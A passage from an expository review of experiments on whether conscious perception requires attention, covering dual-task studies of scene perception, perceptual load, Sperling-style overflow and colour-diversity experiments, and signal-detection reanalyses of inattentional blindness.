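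The results were similar when participants looked for vehicles, so the effect is not limited to animals. A follow-up, *Why does natural scene categorization require little attention?* (2005), reports that removing colour from the scenes did not make the task significantly more demanding. But telling a T from an L no longer required full attention once the letters were upright. The follow-up suggests that familiarity and meaningfulness affect how much attention a judgement requires. Stimuli therefore probably do not divide neatly into those that need attention and those that do not.

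### What would show that attention was used up

The disc results are good evidence that the letter task took attention away from the side of the screen. Participants had too little attention left to tell red-green from green-red, but they may still have had some. If judging a disc takes half of a person's attention and spotting an animal takes a twentieth, a letter task that used nine-tenths would produce the pattern in the table.

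Participants' mistakes on about a quarter of the trials don't prove that the letters used all their attention. In *The attentional requirements of consciousness*, Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues (2012) point out that people also make mistakes when a display gives them too little information. Similarly, someone on a bad telephone line may gain nothing from listening harder. Li and colleagues made the letter task harder by shortening the display, so the mistakes may have come from lack of time rather than lack of attention. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that any single task can engage all of a person's attention for long.

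Two tasks may also fail to interfere because they use different resources. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tracked two sets of moving objects. The tasks interfered when both sets were in the same half of the visual field, but not when one set was in each half. Location is unlikely to explain Li's results, because the discs also appeared away from the centre and performance on them did suffer. The results might instead reflect separate resources for different kinds of stimulus, if photographs of scenes require little of whatever people use to discriminate letters and discs.

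Participants also had good reason to attend to the photographs, because they knew one was coming, knew they were looking for animals, and had to answer about it first. Even if their spatial attention stayed on the letters, they may have used feature-based attention to look for properties typical of animals. They may also have spread a little attention over the whole screen.

To show that the main task used up attention, an experimenter would have to establish that a lack of attention limited performance on it, that the second task draws on the same resource, and that making the main task even harder does not affect the second task any further. Equal accuracy with and without the letters does not establish any of these.

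A separate problem is that Li and colleagues measured how accurately people responded to the photographs, not whether they consciously saw them. Unconscious processing could have helped participants get some trials right, as researchers claim it does with masked digits. Few people would suppose that it helped with every correct answer, but the experiment gives no way to estimate how many.

### Perceptual load

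Lavie, Beck and Konstantinou (2014) argue in *Blinded by the load* that how much attention a main task leaves over depends on its *perceptual load*, the amount of perceptual processing it requires. An experimenter can increase the load by adding more items of different kinds to a display, or by keeping the display the same and asking for a more complex judgement, such as one about a combination of colour and shape instead of colour alone.

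Perceptual load differs from difficulty. A task that burdens working memory can be hard yet make people *more* distractible, because they need working memory to keep track of their priorities. An experimenter who picks a main task only because it is hard may therefore leave people with plenty of spare perceptual capacity.

Lavie and colleagues tested how memory load affects a simple visual judgement. Fourteen people saw coloured squares at the centre of the screen and had to remember either the colour of one square or the colours and positions of six. At the same moment, a striped patch appeared off to one side, and they judged which way it was tilted. Their contrast threshold for the patch rose from 18% with one square to 27% with six, so higher load had much the same effect as making the patch fainter.

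In earlier experiments, people did a visual search while also trying to detect a meaningless squiggle that they expected at the edge of the display. Higher load in the search reduced their sensitivity (d′) to the squiggle but did not change their criterion, so they were not merely more reluctant to report it. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because some of them answered about the squiggle before the search.

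According to load theory, if participants in Li's experiment could still spot animals, the letters had not used all their capacity, and the rest spilled over to the photographs. Lavie and colleagues suggest that scenes and faces need less capacity than other stimuli because higher visual areas send back signals that prepare earlier areas to detect familiar patterns.

This explanation could easily become impossible to refute. If the only evidence that load was too low is that people saw the scene, then seeing a scene could never count against the theory. The theory is testable only if the experimenter decides beforehand which main task has the higher load. It then predicts that people will see scenes less well during that task.

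### Harder main tasks

In *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention* (2011), Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama used main tasks that demanded sustained attention. In one experiment, participants tracked four of eight identical discs moving in front of a coloured checkerboard that changed 15 times a second. On the fifth trial, a photograph of a scene, such as a mountain or a highway, unexpectedly replaced the second-to-last checkerboard. At that rate, the photograph would have lasted about 67 milliseconds, more than twice as long as Li's photographs.

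Sixty-four percent of participants were completely blind to the scene. When later asked to ignore the discs and look for scenes in the background, they detected and classified them with 96% accuracy, so the photographs were easy enough to see.

In the second experiment, participants counted the digits in a stream of letters shown at ten per second. This time the unexpected photograph contained an animal or a vehicle, as in Li's experiment. Half of the participants missed it entirely. Big Think reports that 23% could name its category immediately, so about another quarter needed prompting. When participants attended to the background, they classified such photographs with 93% accuracy.

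These comparisons vary expectation as well as attention, because the participants who watched the background also knew that photographs were coming. Some participants who reported nothing may have seen the scene and forgotten it, or may have been unwilling to mention a faint impression. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who miss unexpected objects tend to be conservative about saying they noticed anything.

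The dual-task part of the study is better evidence, because participants knew they would have to judge the scenes. They judged them less well while doing the main task, but only if that task was demanding enough. According to the summary in APS's *New Research From Psychological Science*, the impairment was related to the difficulty of the task. Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama conclude that earlier experiments had failed to engage attention fully. This is a fair criticism of Li's experiment, because if a harder main task impairs scene perception, the attention left over from an easier one probably helped people perceive the scenes.

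Cohen's results do not show that nobody can see a scene without attention. In the first experiment, 36% of participants saw at least something of the scene, and in the second, half did. Perhaps they had attention to spare, but we cannot tell from the noticing rates. Li's results do not establish that people can see a scene without attention either, because the participants may have had some attention left.

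*Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes* describes an explanation proposed in the 2011 study to reconcile its results with the speed at which people categorise scenes. Under this explanation, some scene processing may happen without attention and influence which category people choose, while awareness of the gist requires at least some attention. Part of the accuracy in Li's experiment might then reflect processing that participants were not aware of. Testing this idea requires collecting visibility ratings as well as measuring accuracy.

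*Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, a recent paper, found that awareness of gist was more graded under high load. In its experiment, 25 people looked for an X or an N in a ring of letters laid over a grey photograph, then said whether the photograph showed an indoor or an outdoor scene. The other letters were all Os in the easy condition and a mixture in the hard one. Accuracy on the letters fell from 87% to 75% in the hard condition, but accuracy on the scenes fell only from 79.4% to 76.9%. The contrast at which people's accuracy reached the midpoint of its range rose from 8.3% to 9.7%.

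Li and colleagues could easily have missed a drop in accuracy this small. If each participant judged all 1,056 test photographs, the standard error of one person's accuracy would have been about 1.3 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between the two conditions would have been larger. A drop of two or three points would often not be significant for any individual.

But in the newer experiment, the letters lay on top of the scene, so it did not directly test seeing without spatial attention. Participants also answered about the letters first, so they may have done worse on the scene partly because they forgot it while working out a harder answer about the letters.

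### Detecting an animal without identifying it

Someone who correctly reports an animal may have seen much less than a whole animal. In *Perception of objects in natural scenes and the role of attention*, Evans and Treisman describe experiments, published in 2005, that tested how much people know about the targets they detect. Participants looked for animals or vehicles in a rapid series of photographs, each shown for 75 milliseconds. They detected just under three-quarters of the targets. The researchers then asked what the target was and whether it had been on the left, right or in the centre.

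Participants could identify the broad class, such as mammal or bird, for 78% of the animals they detected, but the particular kind, such as bear or snake, for only 43%. For vehicles, the figures were 84% and 53%. Participants located the targets correctly only 53 to 56% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

Evans and Treisman suggest that people detect animals from any of a loose set of features, without binding those features into an object. A patch of fur or a pair of eyes might be enough for them to press the button. If so, photographs of people should make animals harder to detect, because people and animals share many features, even when the photographs are upside down. They take their results to support the idea.

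They also tested attention by adding a second target to the series. Identifying the first target made people worse at detecting a second one that appeared within the next 800 to 1,000 milliseconds. They concluded that identifying a target requires attention, whereas detecting one may depend on features that people process in parallel.

In Li's vehicle experiment, half of the photographs without vehicles contained animals, so participants could not simply respond to any object in the foreground. They could still have used scattered features. Koch and Tsuchiya could correctly reply that someone who is aware of fur somewhere in a picture is still aware of something, but this is a more modest claim. Even if participants needed almost no attention to answer "animal", they may not have experienced an animal in a particular place, which is what most people understand by seeing one.

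### The 2012 exchange

Cohen and colleagues argue that attention is necessary but not sufficient for awareness. They suggest that information must stay active long enough for widely separated regions of cortex to process it together, and that attention keeps it active.

They also point out that claims of awareness without attention rest on null results. When a second task makes no difference, it may have been too easy or taken the wrong kind of attention. They propose testing any stimulus in four ways: as a surprise during a main task, in the attentional blink, in a dual task, and in a test of change blindness, in which people miss a change between two pictures separated by a blank. If any of these can keep the stimulus out of awareness, they conclude that awareness of it requires attention. Scenes, animals, vehicles and faces all fail at least one test. During the attentional blink, people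 can also miss features that normally "pop out" of a display, such as the one red item among green ones.

Tsuchiya and colleagues reply that this rule is too strict. They argue that each of the four tasks alters processing in ways other than changing attention, and that these effects depend on the stimuli and on what participants have to do. They had claimed only that attention and awareness can dissociate under particular conditions, not that awareness survives every way of withdrawing attention.

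They are right about the rule. To notice a change, people have to remember one picture and compare it with the next, so someone could see an animal clearly in both pictures and still miss that it had changed. The attentional blink isn't a pure test of attention either, if Lamy is right that it results from becoming aware of the first target. Cohen and colleagues look for explanations other than attention when a stimulus passes a test, and they should do the same when it fails one. Their objection to Li's experiment doesn't depend on the rule, though, only on the finding that a more demanding main task makes scenes harder to judge.

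Cohen and colleagues had already responded to restricting the claim to top-down attention in their original article. If someone drops a hammer on their foot, they will certainly feel it, whatever they were attending to. Cohen and colleagues would say that the blow captures bottom-up attention and then becomes conscious, while their opponents could say that it becomes conscious first and then attracts attention. Cohen and colleagues concede that there is currently no way to test which order is correct. But they argue that even the restricted claim fails for scenes, animals and faces, because people miss these during tasks that engage top-down attention, and in the attentional blink they are often looking for the very thing they miss.

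This answer works for the stimuli tested. It is weaker against the example of a single bar on an empty screen, where nothing competes with the bar. A visual main task puts something else on the screen, so the bar is no longer alone, and being alone is supposed to be what makes attention unnecessary.

*Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) agrees that every task seems to require some attention, but explains differently why people perform worse when they do two tasks at once. It treats the two tasks as a single, more complex decision, and people can handle only so much complexity. If so, scene judgements may get worse in a dual task even though participants have not withdrawn any selective attention from the scene. The worse performance that Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama found would then show that people have a limited capacity for decisions, but not that they need to select a scene in order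 to see it.

### Who has to prove what

Both sides in the 2012 exchange accept that a main task may not use all of a person's attention. If they are right, no dual-task experiment can refute the claim that attention is necessary for consciousness, because a defender can attribute whatever people still see to leftover attention.

Experimenters could still make that defence more or less plausible. They could increase the perceptual load of the main task in several steps and, at each step, measure sensitivity and visibility for a scene, with discs as a comparison. Suppose performance on the main task kept falling and performance on the discs stayed at chance, but sensitivity to the scene levelled off well above zero and people still said they saw it. Leftover attention would then be a poor explanation of the plateau, because it should have shrunk with each step. If sensitivity and visibility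 for the scene both fell to zero, that would support the view that attention is necessary for seeing that kind of scene. Either way, the experiment would not have tested people with no attention at all.

Anyone who claims that people can see without attention has to show that attention was absent, and no dual-task experiment has done so. Li's participants had less attention available than they needed to judge a disc, but nobody has measured how much they had, so even "near absence" goes beyond the evidence.

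People who claim that attention is always necessary for consciousness must also support their claim, because it is universal. They need a measure of leftover attention that does not depend on whether people saw the scene, and evidence that people stop seeing scenes when no attention is left. Pointing out that their opponents never reduced attention to zero is not enough, especially if they believe that no experimenter could.

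## Test what is seen outside the items a viewer must report

People who glance at a crowded display usually say they saw all of it, but they can report only a few items. Experimenters have tried to find out whether viewers experience the other items and, if so, whether they do so without attending to them.

### Sperling's letters and Block's inference

Joshua Myers describes the classic experiment in a prize-winning student essay. In 1960 George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. When asked to name all the letters, they managed about four. In another version, a tone played after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, and people could name most of the letters in that row. They didn't know beforehand which row they would have to report, so they must still have had information about most of the array when the tone sounded. Psychologists call this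 brief store iconic memory. It fades within about half a second, before people can transfer more than a few letters to working memory.

Sperling's participants insisted they had seen more than they could report. Block concludes that they experienced the specific shapes of nearly all the letters but had access to only about four. In his terms, phenomenal consciousness "overflows" access.

Myers replies that most of the letters may have been represented unconsciously until the tone directed attention to one row. Participants could have seen that there were letters everywhere without seeing which letters they were. He cites an experiment by Sergent and colleagues in which directing attention to a stimulus after it disappeared raised people's ratings of how visible it had been. This suggests that attention can produce an experience of a stimulus that is already gone, although people might also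 rate a stimulus as more visible because they remember it better.

Block's inference is about access and does not imply that experience can occur without attention. Before the tone, any row might have mattered, so participants had good reason to spread their attention over the whole array. Perhaps this diffuse attention made all the letters conscious, and working memory then limited how many letters participants could report. In that case, overflow would be real, but experience would still require attention. Conversely, if someone saw a lamp without attending to it and could describe it perfectly, they would have awareness without attention but no overflow. Myers uses the claims about overflow and attention interchangeably because he treats attention as the form of access that Block's evidence is about. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves out attention spread thinly over a display.

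### Judging colours at no cost

People can report only about four of the letters, so asking about more of them would not show whether people had experienced them all. In *We See More Than We Can Report*, Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014) instead asked about colour diversity, which is an ensemble statistic, a summary property of many items. Colour diversity depends on many individual colours, but a person can remember it as simply "low" or "high".

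Participants saw 24 coloured letters in four rows for 300 milliseconds. A white rectangle had already marked the row to remember. After a 900-millisecond blank, a small square marked one position in that row, and participants named the letter that had been there. They then judged the colour diversity of the other three rows. The colours came from all around the colour wheel in high-diversity displays and from six neighbouring hues in low-diversity ones.

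In one experiment, nine people held an average of 2.94 letters in memory when they did only the letter task and 3.08 when they also judged the colours. They were right about the colours 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the experimenters told them to attend to the colours first, colour accuracy rose to 75%, but the average number of letters they held in memory fell to 2.47. Judging the colours therefore seemed to impair memory for the letters only when people deliberately attended to the colours.

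Nine people is a small sample, but the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval that excludes a drop of more than about 0.15 letters on the letter task when participants also judged colours. Practice is a more serious concern. Participants did the letter task alone first, so they may have improved at it before they had to judge colours as well, which could have hidden a small drop.

Bronfman and colleagues tested whether people could judge diversity without seeing the colours. They showed 12 new participants the letters for about 17 milliseconds, followed by masks. When participants said they had not seen the colours, they were right about diversity only 47% of the time, compared with 68% when they had partly seen them and 84% when they had seen them well. In a similar experiment, people could pick out the dominant colour, red or blue, even when they reported no experience of colour.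 Awareness therefore seems necessary for judging diversity but not for identifying the dominant colour. But these experiments used masks to limit what people saw, whereas the main ones limited attention and left the letters on the screen much longer. People might process the colours more fully without awareness under those conditions.

### Missing a change in every colour

Bronfman and colleagues argue that people must briefly experience the individual colours, because a blurred impression would not be enough to judge their diversity. Ward, Bear and Scholl (2016), in *Can you perceive ensembles without perceiving individuals?*, tested this by changing the colour of every letter halfway through the trial while keeping the diversity the same. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017), in *Perception of ensemble statistics requires attention*, report that participants in Ward and colleagues' experiments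 judged diversity above chance, at about 65%, even when they failed to notice the change. The visual system may therefore compute diversity from colours that people do not consciously see.

The result does not quite establish that, because participants could have experienced both sets of colours and still missed the difference, as in other tests of change blindness. Ward and colleagues have shown that people can judge diversity without keeping track of individual colours, but not that they never experienced those colours. In *Consciousness without report*, Usher, Bronfman and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the earlier data could mean either that people briefly experience specific items outside the focus of attention or that they experience only a statistical summary. Block needs the first reading, but the second would be enough to support the weaker claim that people are aware of *something*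 outside the row they must remember.

### Making the colour question a surprise

In both sets of experiments, participants knew that a question about colour was coming and could have spread some attention over the other rows. Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues therefore made the question unexpected. Fifty people memorised a row of white letters while the other rows contained letters in many colours. On the eighth trial, the surrounding colours came from a narrow range. After the usual 900-millisecond blank, participants saw three arrays and chose the one that looked most like the display. One array had a narrow range of colours. The other two had varied colours, and one of these had upside-down letters to catch people who merely suspected a trick.

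On this test, 78% of participants chose wrongly. Later in the experiment, the letter sizes unexpectedly changed from varied to uniform, and 58% failed a similar test. Participants remembered fewer letters once they also had to judge colour. The table gives the colour results of all four experiments.

| Colours on earlier trials, then on the surprise trial | Wrong on the surprise test | Letters recalled alone | Letters recalled while judging colour | Colour accuracy while recalling letters |
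|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, then narrow | 78% | 3.60 | 3.08 | 84% |
| Narrow, then varied | 54% | 3.71 | 3.34 | 83% |
| Mixed, then either | 53% | 3.64 | 3.17 | 82% |
| Mixed, then either, after training on colour | 67% | 3.90 | 3.40 | 62% |

A person guessing among three pictures would be wrong 67% of the time. On the first size test, participants did slightly better than that, as we would expect if about 13% noticed the sizes and the rest guessed. On the first colour test, they did significantly worse than guessing, which ignorance alone cannot explain. Most chose the varied colours they had seen on every earlier trial, so their answers may reflect what they had come to expect.

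In the third experiment, which mixed the earlier trials, participants still mostly picked varied colours whatever had been on the screen. Of those who had just been shown varied colours, 80% chose correctly, compared with only 14% of those shown a narrow range. Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues suggest that varied colours may attract more attention, either during the trial or when people choose among the pictures.

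The test may also have measured memory. Participants might have experienced the colours and then forgotten them, because iconic memory would have faded before the three pictures appeared. Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues reply that participants only had to recognise the display, and that no mask followed it. They also cite an experiment by Arien Mack and colleagues in which participants usually had to report coloured circles around an array of letters. When the letters were unexpectedly missing, half of the participants failed to notice. They are unlikely to have briefly experienced an empty space and then remembered letters in it.

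That is a good argument about the missing letters, but it does not settle the colour results. Bronfman's participants waited just as long before answering and also had to report a letter first, but they knew they should remember something about the colours. People given the surprise test had no such intention and little reason to attend to the colours, so they could have failed because they weren't trying to remember or because they weren't attending. Training people on colour diversity beforehand, as in the fourth experiment, does not separate these explanations.

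Participants remembered about half a letter fewer when they also had to judge colour, which is evidence that the two tasks can compete. Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues think their participants paid more attention to the colours than Bronfman's participants, because Bronfman's had hundreds of trials and were told to treat colour as secondary. The higher colour accuracy in the first three experiments fits this explanation. The fourth experiment fits it poorly, because participants judged colour correctly only 62% of the time and still remembered half a letter fewer.

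### Two attempts to avoid these problems

In *Ensemble perception requires attention*, Kimchi and Sabary (2025) used a measure that did not depend on memory for the background. Participants compared two small central patterns while the average size of surrounding circles, or the average tilt of surrounding lines, either changed or stayed the same. If people registered the average without attending to it, a change in the background should have made it easier to answer "different" about the centre and harder to answer "same". Kimchi and Sabary found no such effect, though the response-time evidence for circles was inconclusive. Other participants, who attended to the background, could detect changes in the average.

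Across four experiments, only 44 of 90 participants correctly answered a surprise question about whether the average of the circles or lines had just changed, though 59 said they had seen something besides the central pattern. These results are evidence against automatic averaging, but they don't show whether participants were aware of the circles or lines themselves.

*Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* (Hawkins, Evans and colleagues, 2022) replicated the finding that judging colour diversity near the centre of gaze doesn't reduce letter recall, then tested letters about 21 degrees out. There, 21 people judged colour diversity correctly 74% of the time in the part of the display they had to remember and 66% of the time elsewhere. They also recalled slightly fewer letters when the colour question concerned the other parts. Their colour judgments for those parts were still above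 chance, but their average visibility rating was about 2 on a four-point scale, meaning a vague sense that the letters had colour. This is closer to experiencing a summary than to experiencing each letter's colour, which overflow requires.

### Removing colour from the periphery

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested a more ordinary kind of viewing than looking at flashed letters. People looked freely around filmed scenes in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their gaze. On the fifth trial, the scene stayed in full colour for seven seconds. Everything outside a circle around the point of gaze then faded to grey over five seconds and stayed grey for another eight. The experimenters asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether people had noticed anything different about the colours. Each condition had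 40 people.

| Radius of the coloured circle | Noticed the loss of colour | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 70% | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% | 50% |
| 25° | 35% | 65% |
| 32.5° | 17% | 83% |

The smallest circle would cover less than 5% of a person's normal visual field. All the participants could see the effect when the experimenters showed it to them afterwards, so the eye's poorer colour vision away from the centre does not explain why they missed it. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of colour. On average, they could detect it half the time when it began about 37.5° from the point of gaze.

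Participants had eight seconds to notice the grey surroundings, so it is less plausible here than with flashed letters that they had a fleeting experience and forgot it before they could report it, though Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out forgetting. Because the colour faded slowly, people may also have experienced a grey periphery without noticing that it used to be coloured. Some of those who said "no" may still have registered something, since *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who deny noticing an unexpected object can, as a group, report its features above chance. The virtual-reality results are strong evidence that people overestimate how much peripheral colour they notice, but they do not show that people had no experience of the periphery, and nobody measured how much attention it received.

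If people take in so little peripheral colour, memory may help explain why the world still seems colourful. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had 12 people study scenes and then turn their heads towards a view that was grey outside the centre. They noticed the loss of colour on 33% of trials after a glimpse of the adjacent part of the scene, and on none after a neutral grey image. With six people in each group and one critical trial per person, 33% would be two people, so the result at most justifies a larger experiment.

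### Experiences that seem to need no selection

Some proposed examples of awareness without attention involve no competing task. Aru and Bachmann (2013), in *Phenomenal awareness can emerge without attention*, point to dreams, hallucinations and phosphenes, which are flashes that people see when a magnetic pulse stimulates their visual cortex. They claim only that these experiences can arise without *top-down* attention.

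Dreamers usually have little control over what they dream about. Some control returns in lucid dreams, and Aru and Bachmann take the peculiar feeling of these dreams as further evidence that ordinary dreams lack top-down attention. But a dreamer who cannot choose what to attend to may still attend to one thing over another, such as a face in a crowd. A similar objection applies to hallucinations. Aru and Bachmann observe that patients with tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, cannot get rid of it by not attending to it, but a persistent sound may capture attention even when the patient tries to ignore it.

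Phosphenes offer a cleaner case because an experimenter can produce one when and where the person does not expect it. Aru and Bachmann claim that someone busy with an unrelated task would still see an unexpected flash, but they cite no experiment that tested this. A test would need a demanding visual task, and sham pulses to measure how often people report a flash when there is none. The stimulating coil also clicks, which might draw attention. Even if people saw the flash, some of their attention might already have been spread over the visual field.

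The same reply applies to a lone object in an empty field, such as Koch and Tsuchiya's single bar. The bar has no competitor, but if attention is a limited resource, that leaves spare capacity, which on Lavie's theory would go to the bar.

Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues describe attention as a zoom lens that can focus on one row of letters or widen to take in the whole display. Their appeal to diffuse attention can be tested, because widening the lens should leave less attention for the row, so people who see more of the surroundings should remember fewer letters. Their own participants showed this loss. Bronfman's participants did not, and Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues suggest that they gave the colours too little attention to measurably affect their memory for letters. Supporting this would require separate evidence of that attention, such as faster detection of a probe in the uncued rows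 when people expect a colour question than when they do not.

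## Surprise the viewer with something unexpected

A viewer who expects a question about the background has a reason to attend to it. In an inattentional blindness experiment, the experimenter tells participants only about their main task and adds an object they have no reason to look for. Each person can give only one useful answer, because anyone who has been asked about an unexpected object will watch for the next one.

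### The cross and the gorilla

In experiments that Arien Mack and Irvin Rock published in 1998, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the critical trial, after a few ordinary ones, an unannounced shape appeared to one side at the same time as the cross. The experimenters then asked whether participants had noticed anything that had not been there before. In some versions, more than 80% said no.

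In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half the viewers missed a gorilla that was on screen for five seconds. The researchers asked viewers four increasingly specific questions about the unexpected event, ending with whether they had seen it cross the screen. Only one person who didn't mention it at the first question mentioned it at a later one.

Many experimenters add a final trial in which participants ignore the main task and look for anything extra. If nearly everyone sees the object on this trial, it was not too faint or brief to see.

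These results are among the best-known evidence that awareness requires attention, and supporters of Dehaene's workspace theory, Prinz's theory and the attention schema theory all cite them. The argument assumes that people who said "no" had no experience of the object, that they had not attended to it, and that the lack of attention explains the lack of experience. Rock and his colleagues stated the first assumption in 1992, writing that such people have "no awareness at all of the stimulus object". But people may also say "no" out of caution, because they doubt that what they saw counts as unusual or worry that admitting to it will suggest they were neglecting their task.

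### Asking people who said "no" to guess

Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips tested the first assumption in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). They recruited about 25,000 people online for five experiments, each with one critical trial per person, and analysed data from about 19,000 of them after exclusions. Earlier studies of what people pick up from objects they don't notice were much smaller, and a 2022 meta-analysis found that their apparent effects disappeared after correction for publication bias.

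In Experiment 1, a cross appeared for 200 milliseconds on each of four trials. On the fourth, a vertical red line appeared at the same time near the left or right edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told everyone that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of the 107 who had denied noticing it, 68 (63.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 73%) chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

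To convert this into d′, Nartker and colleagues treated a line on the left as the signal. People who had denied noticing the line answered "left" for 72.6% of left-hand lines and 45.5% of right-hand ones, after a small correction. The z-scores of these two rates differ by about 0.71. The formula divides this difference by √2, because choosing between two places, which a person can compare, is easier than detecting something in one. This gives a d′ of 0.51.

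The table shows how often people who denied noticing the object answered correctly in each experiment.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Denied noticing it | Correct answers among those who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 200 ms | 28.6% | Side 63.6% |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 200 ms | 27.7% | Colour 58.5% |
| 3 | Red line, 200 ms | 30.9% | Side 55.8% |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour 65.4%, shape 54.1%, side 52.0% |
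| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29.0% | Colour 52.5%, shape 54.5%, side 50.6% |

In Experiments 4 and 5, participants counted how often squares bounced off the walls of a box while a circle or triangle crossed it. People who denied noticing the shape could not reliably say which side it had been on, but they identified its colour and outline slightly more often than chance.

The colour result in Experiment 4 is misleading. Some participants counted black squares and others counted white ones, and the unexpected shape was also black or white. People missed it 87% of the time when its colour differed from the squares they were counting, but only 29% of the time when it matched. Someone who had seen nothing could reason that they would have noticed a matching shape, guess the other colour, and usually be right. When no extra shape appeared, about 80% of people guessed the colour opposite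 to the squares they had counted. In Experiment 5 everyone counted white squares and the shape was orange or green, which removed this clue. The d′ for colour fell from 0.82 to 0.12, still reliably above zero.

### How cautious the answers were

In three of the experiments, some participants were shown no extra object on the critical trial but still answered the question about noticing one. Their answers let the experimenters calculate a false-alarm rate and therefore a criterion, which Nartker and colleagues believe nobody had done for this question before.

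In Experiment 5, the extra object appeared for 8,069 people, and 71% of them said they had noticed something. It did not appear for another 2,761, and 7.2% of them said the same. The researchers added 0.5 to each of the four counts, a standard way to avoid infinite values, which gave a hit rate of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.073. Since z(0.71) is about 0.553 and z(0.073) is about −1.454:

d′ = 0.553 − (−1.454) ≈ 2.01

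c = −½[0.553 + (−1.454)] ≈ 0.45

The group therefore leaned towards "no". An unbiased group with the same sensitivity would have said "no" to about 16% of the objects instead of 29%. It would also have said "yes" about 16% of the time when there was no object, more than twice as often as these participants did. The bias was smaller in Experiment 2 (c = 0.31) and larger in Experiment 4 (c = 0.85).

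A reviewer whose comments appear with *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* doubts that this analysis suits the task. For c to be zero in Experiment 5, about 800 (29%) of the 2,761 people who were shown no object would have had to say they noticed one. The reviewer finds this hard to imagine, since the objects are easy to see with a little attention. Nartker and colleagues reply that signal detection theory applies wherever people must tell two kinds of event apart, and that inattention may make even a conspicuous object hard to detect.

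The reviewer's figure is too high because it assumes that the hit rate stays at 71% while false alarms rise, which would make the group much less sensitive as well as less cautious. With sensitivity held constant, the neutral false-alarm rate is the 16% given above. Many people would still report something that was not there, and leaning towards "no" is sensible when nobody has led you to expect anything. On this model, people were biased towards "no", but that does not mean they had an experience and failed to report it.

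People who say "no" should retain some information even without a bias. Selecting them after the fact raises a problem related to one that Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024) identify in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, where trials are selected by their visibility ratings. If the values from Experiment 5 are correct, people who missed the object had, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations more evidence than people whose display had no object. With a neutral criterion, they would still have had about 0.5 standard deviations more.

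### People who were sure they had seen nothing

Perhaps only the people who were unsure of their "no" had perceived anything. In Experiment 3, people therefore rated their confidence from 0 to 3 after saying whether they had noticed anything. Those who said "no" located the line correctly 65.6% of the time when their confidence was 0, 58.8% when it was 1, 49.4% when it was 2, and 56.4% when it was 3.

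Nartker and colleagues calculated a sensitivity (d′) of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.60) for the 204 people in the most confident group. Phillips told The Transmitter that the team had regarded this group as the hardest test of whether any sensitivity remained.

The result is fragile. The 601 people who were one step less confident did no better than chance. When the researchers combined the two groups, as planned if either was too small, accuracy was 51.2% and d′ was 0.12, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). It is odd that the people surest they had noticed nothing did better than those slightly less sure. The reviewer suggested that this was due to 18 of the 204, who said they were highly confident they had noticed nothing and then said they were highly confident about which side the line was on. Fourteen of the 18 were right, and the reviewer thinks they misread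 the scale or answered carelessly.

Nartker and colleagues reply that the two answers are compatible. A radiologist can be 95% sure that a scan shows no tumour and also sure that any tumour present would be benign. They also argue that if people had misread the scale, they should have done so equally often after answering "yes", but only 1% of the confident noticers gave the lowest confidence rating for the line's location. They report that the pattern remained above chance when they excluded the 18.

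Their reply shows that the 18 people were not necessarily confused, but the result still depends heavily on them. Of the other 186 people, 101 (54.3%) were correct, a score that guessing would often produce in a group that size. People who hesitantly said "no" clearly did better than chance, but the evidence about people who were certain is too weak to conclude much.

### A group treated as one observer

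Nobody can estimate one person's d′ from one trial, so Nartker and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, as if a single "super subject" had completed thousands of critical trials. This assumes a stable criterion, which surely varies between people. They argue that such variation does not affect choices between two places, and that in the other tasks it would make sensitivity look lower than it is. But a d′ above zero for the group does not show that any particular person who said "no" had seen anything.

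The reviewer proposes a simpler interpretation of the same data. In Experiment 1, 39 of the people who said "no" chose the wrong side, so about 39 others probably chose the right side by luck. That leaves about 29 who knew where the line was. If they count as having noticed it, the rate of blindness falls from 28.6% to 20.9%. Similar corrections in Experiment 5 lower the rate by about 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the question. On this interpretation, simple yes/no questions slightly exaggerate inattentional blindness, and most people who say they saw nothing are right.

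Those 29 who said "no" may have seen the line but not thought it was "unusual", since lines are common in psychology experiments. Nartker and colleagues answer that the question in Experiments 4 and 5 did not include that word, and people who said "no" still performed above chance.

They also reject sorting people into those who saw and those who did not. Someone who is right on 70% of trials might see perfectly on 40% of them and guess on the rest, or she might have a little information on every trial. In their view, inattention weakens perception by degrees, so d′ describes the result better than a count of inattentionally blind people.

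The total number of correct answers is consistent with both readings, but comparing accuracy across the questions in Experiment 5 gives some evidence about which is right. People who noticed the object were about 97% accurate on its shape and 94% on its side. If some of those who said "no" had seen it equally well, they would have to make up about 10% of that group to explain its 54.5% accuracy on shape. The group's accuracy on side should then have been about 54%, but it was only 50.6%. The margins of error are wide enough that a smaller minority could still fit both results. Even so, the pattern looks more like many people retaining a little information about shape than a few people seeing the whole object and saying "no".

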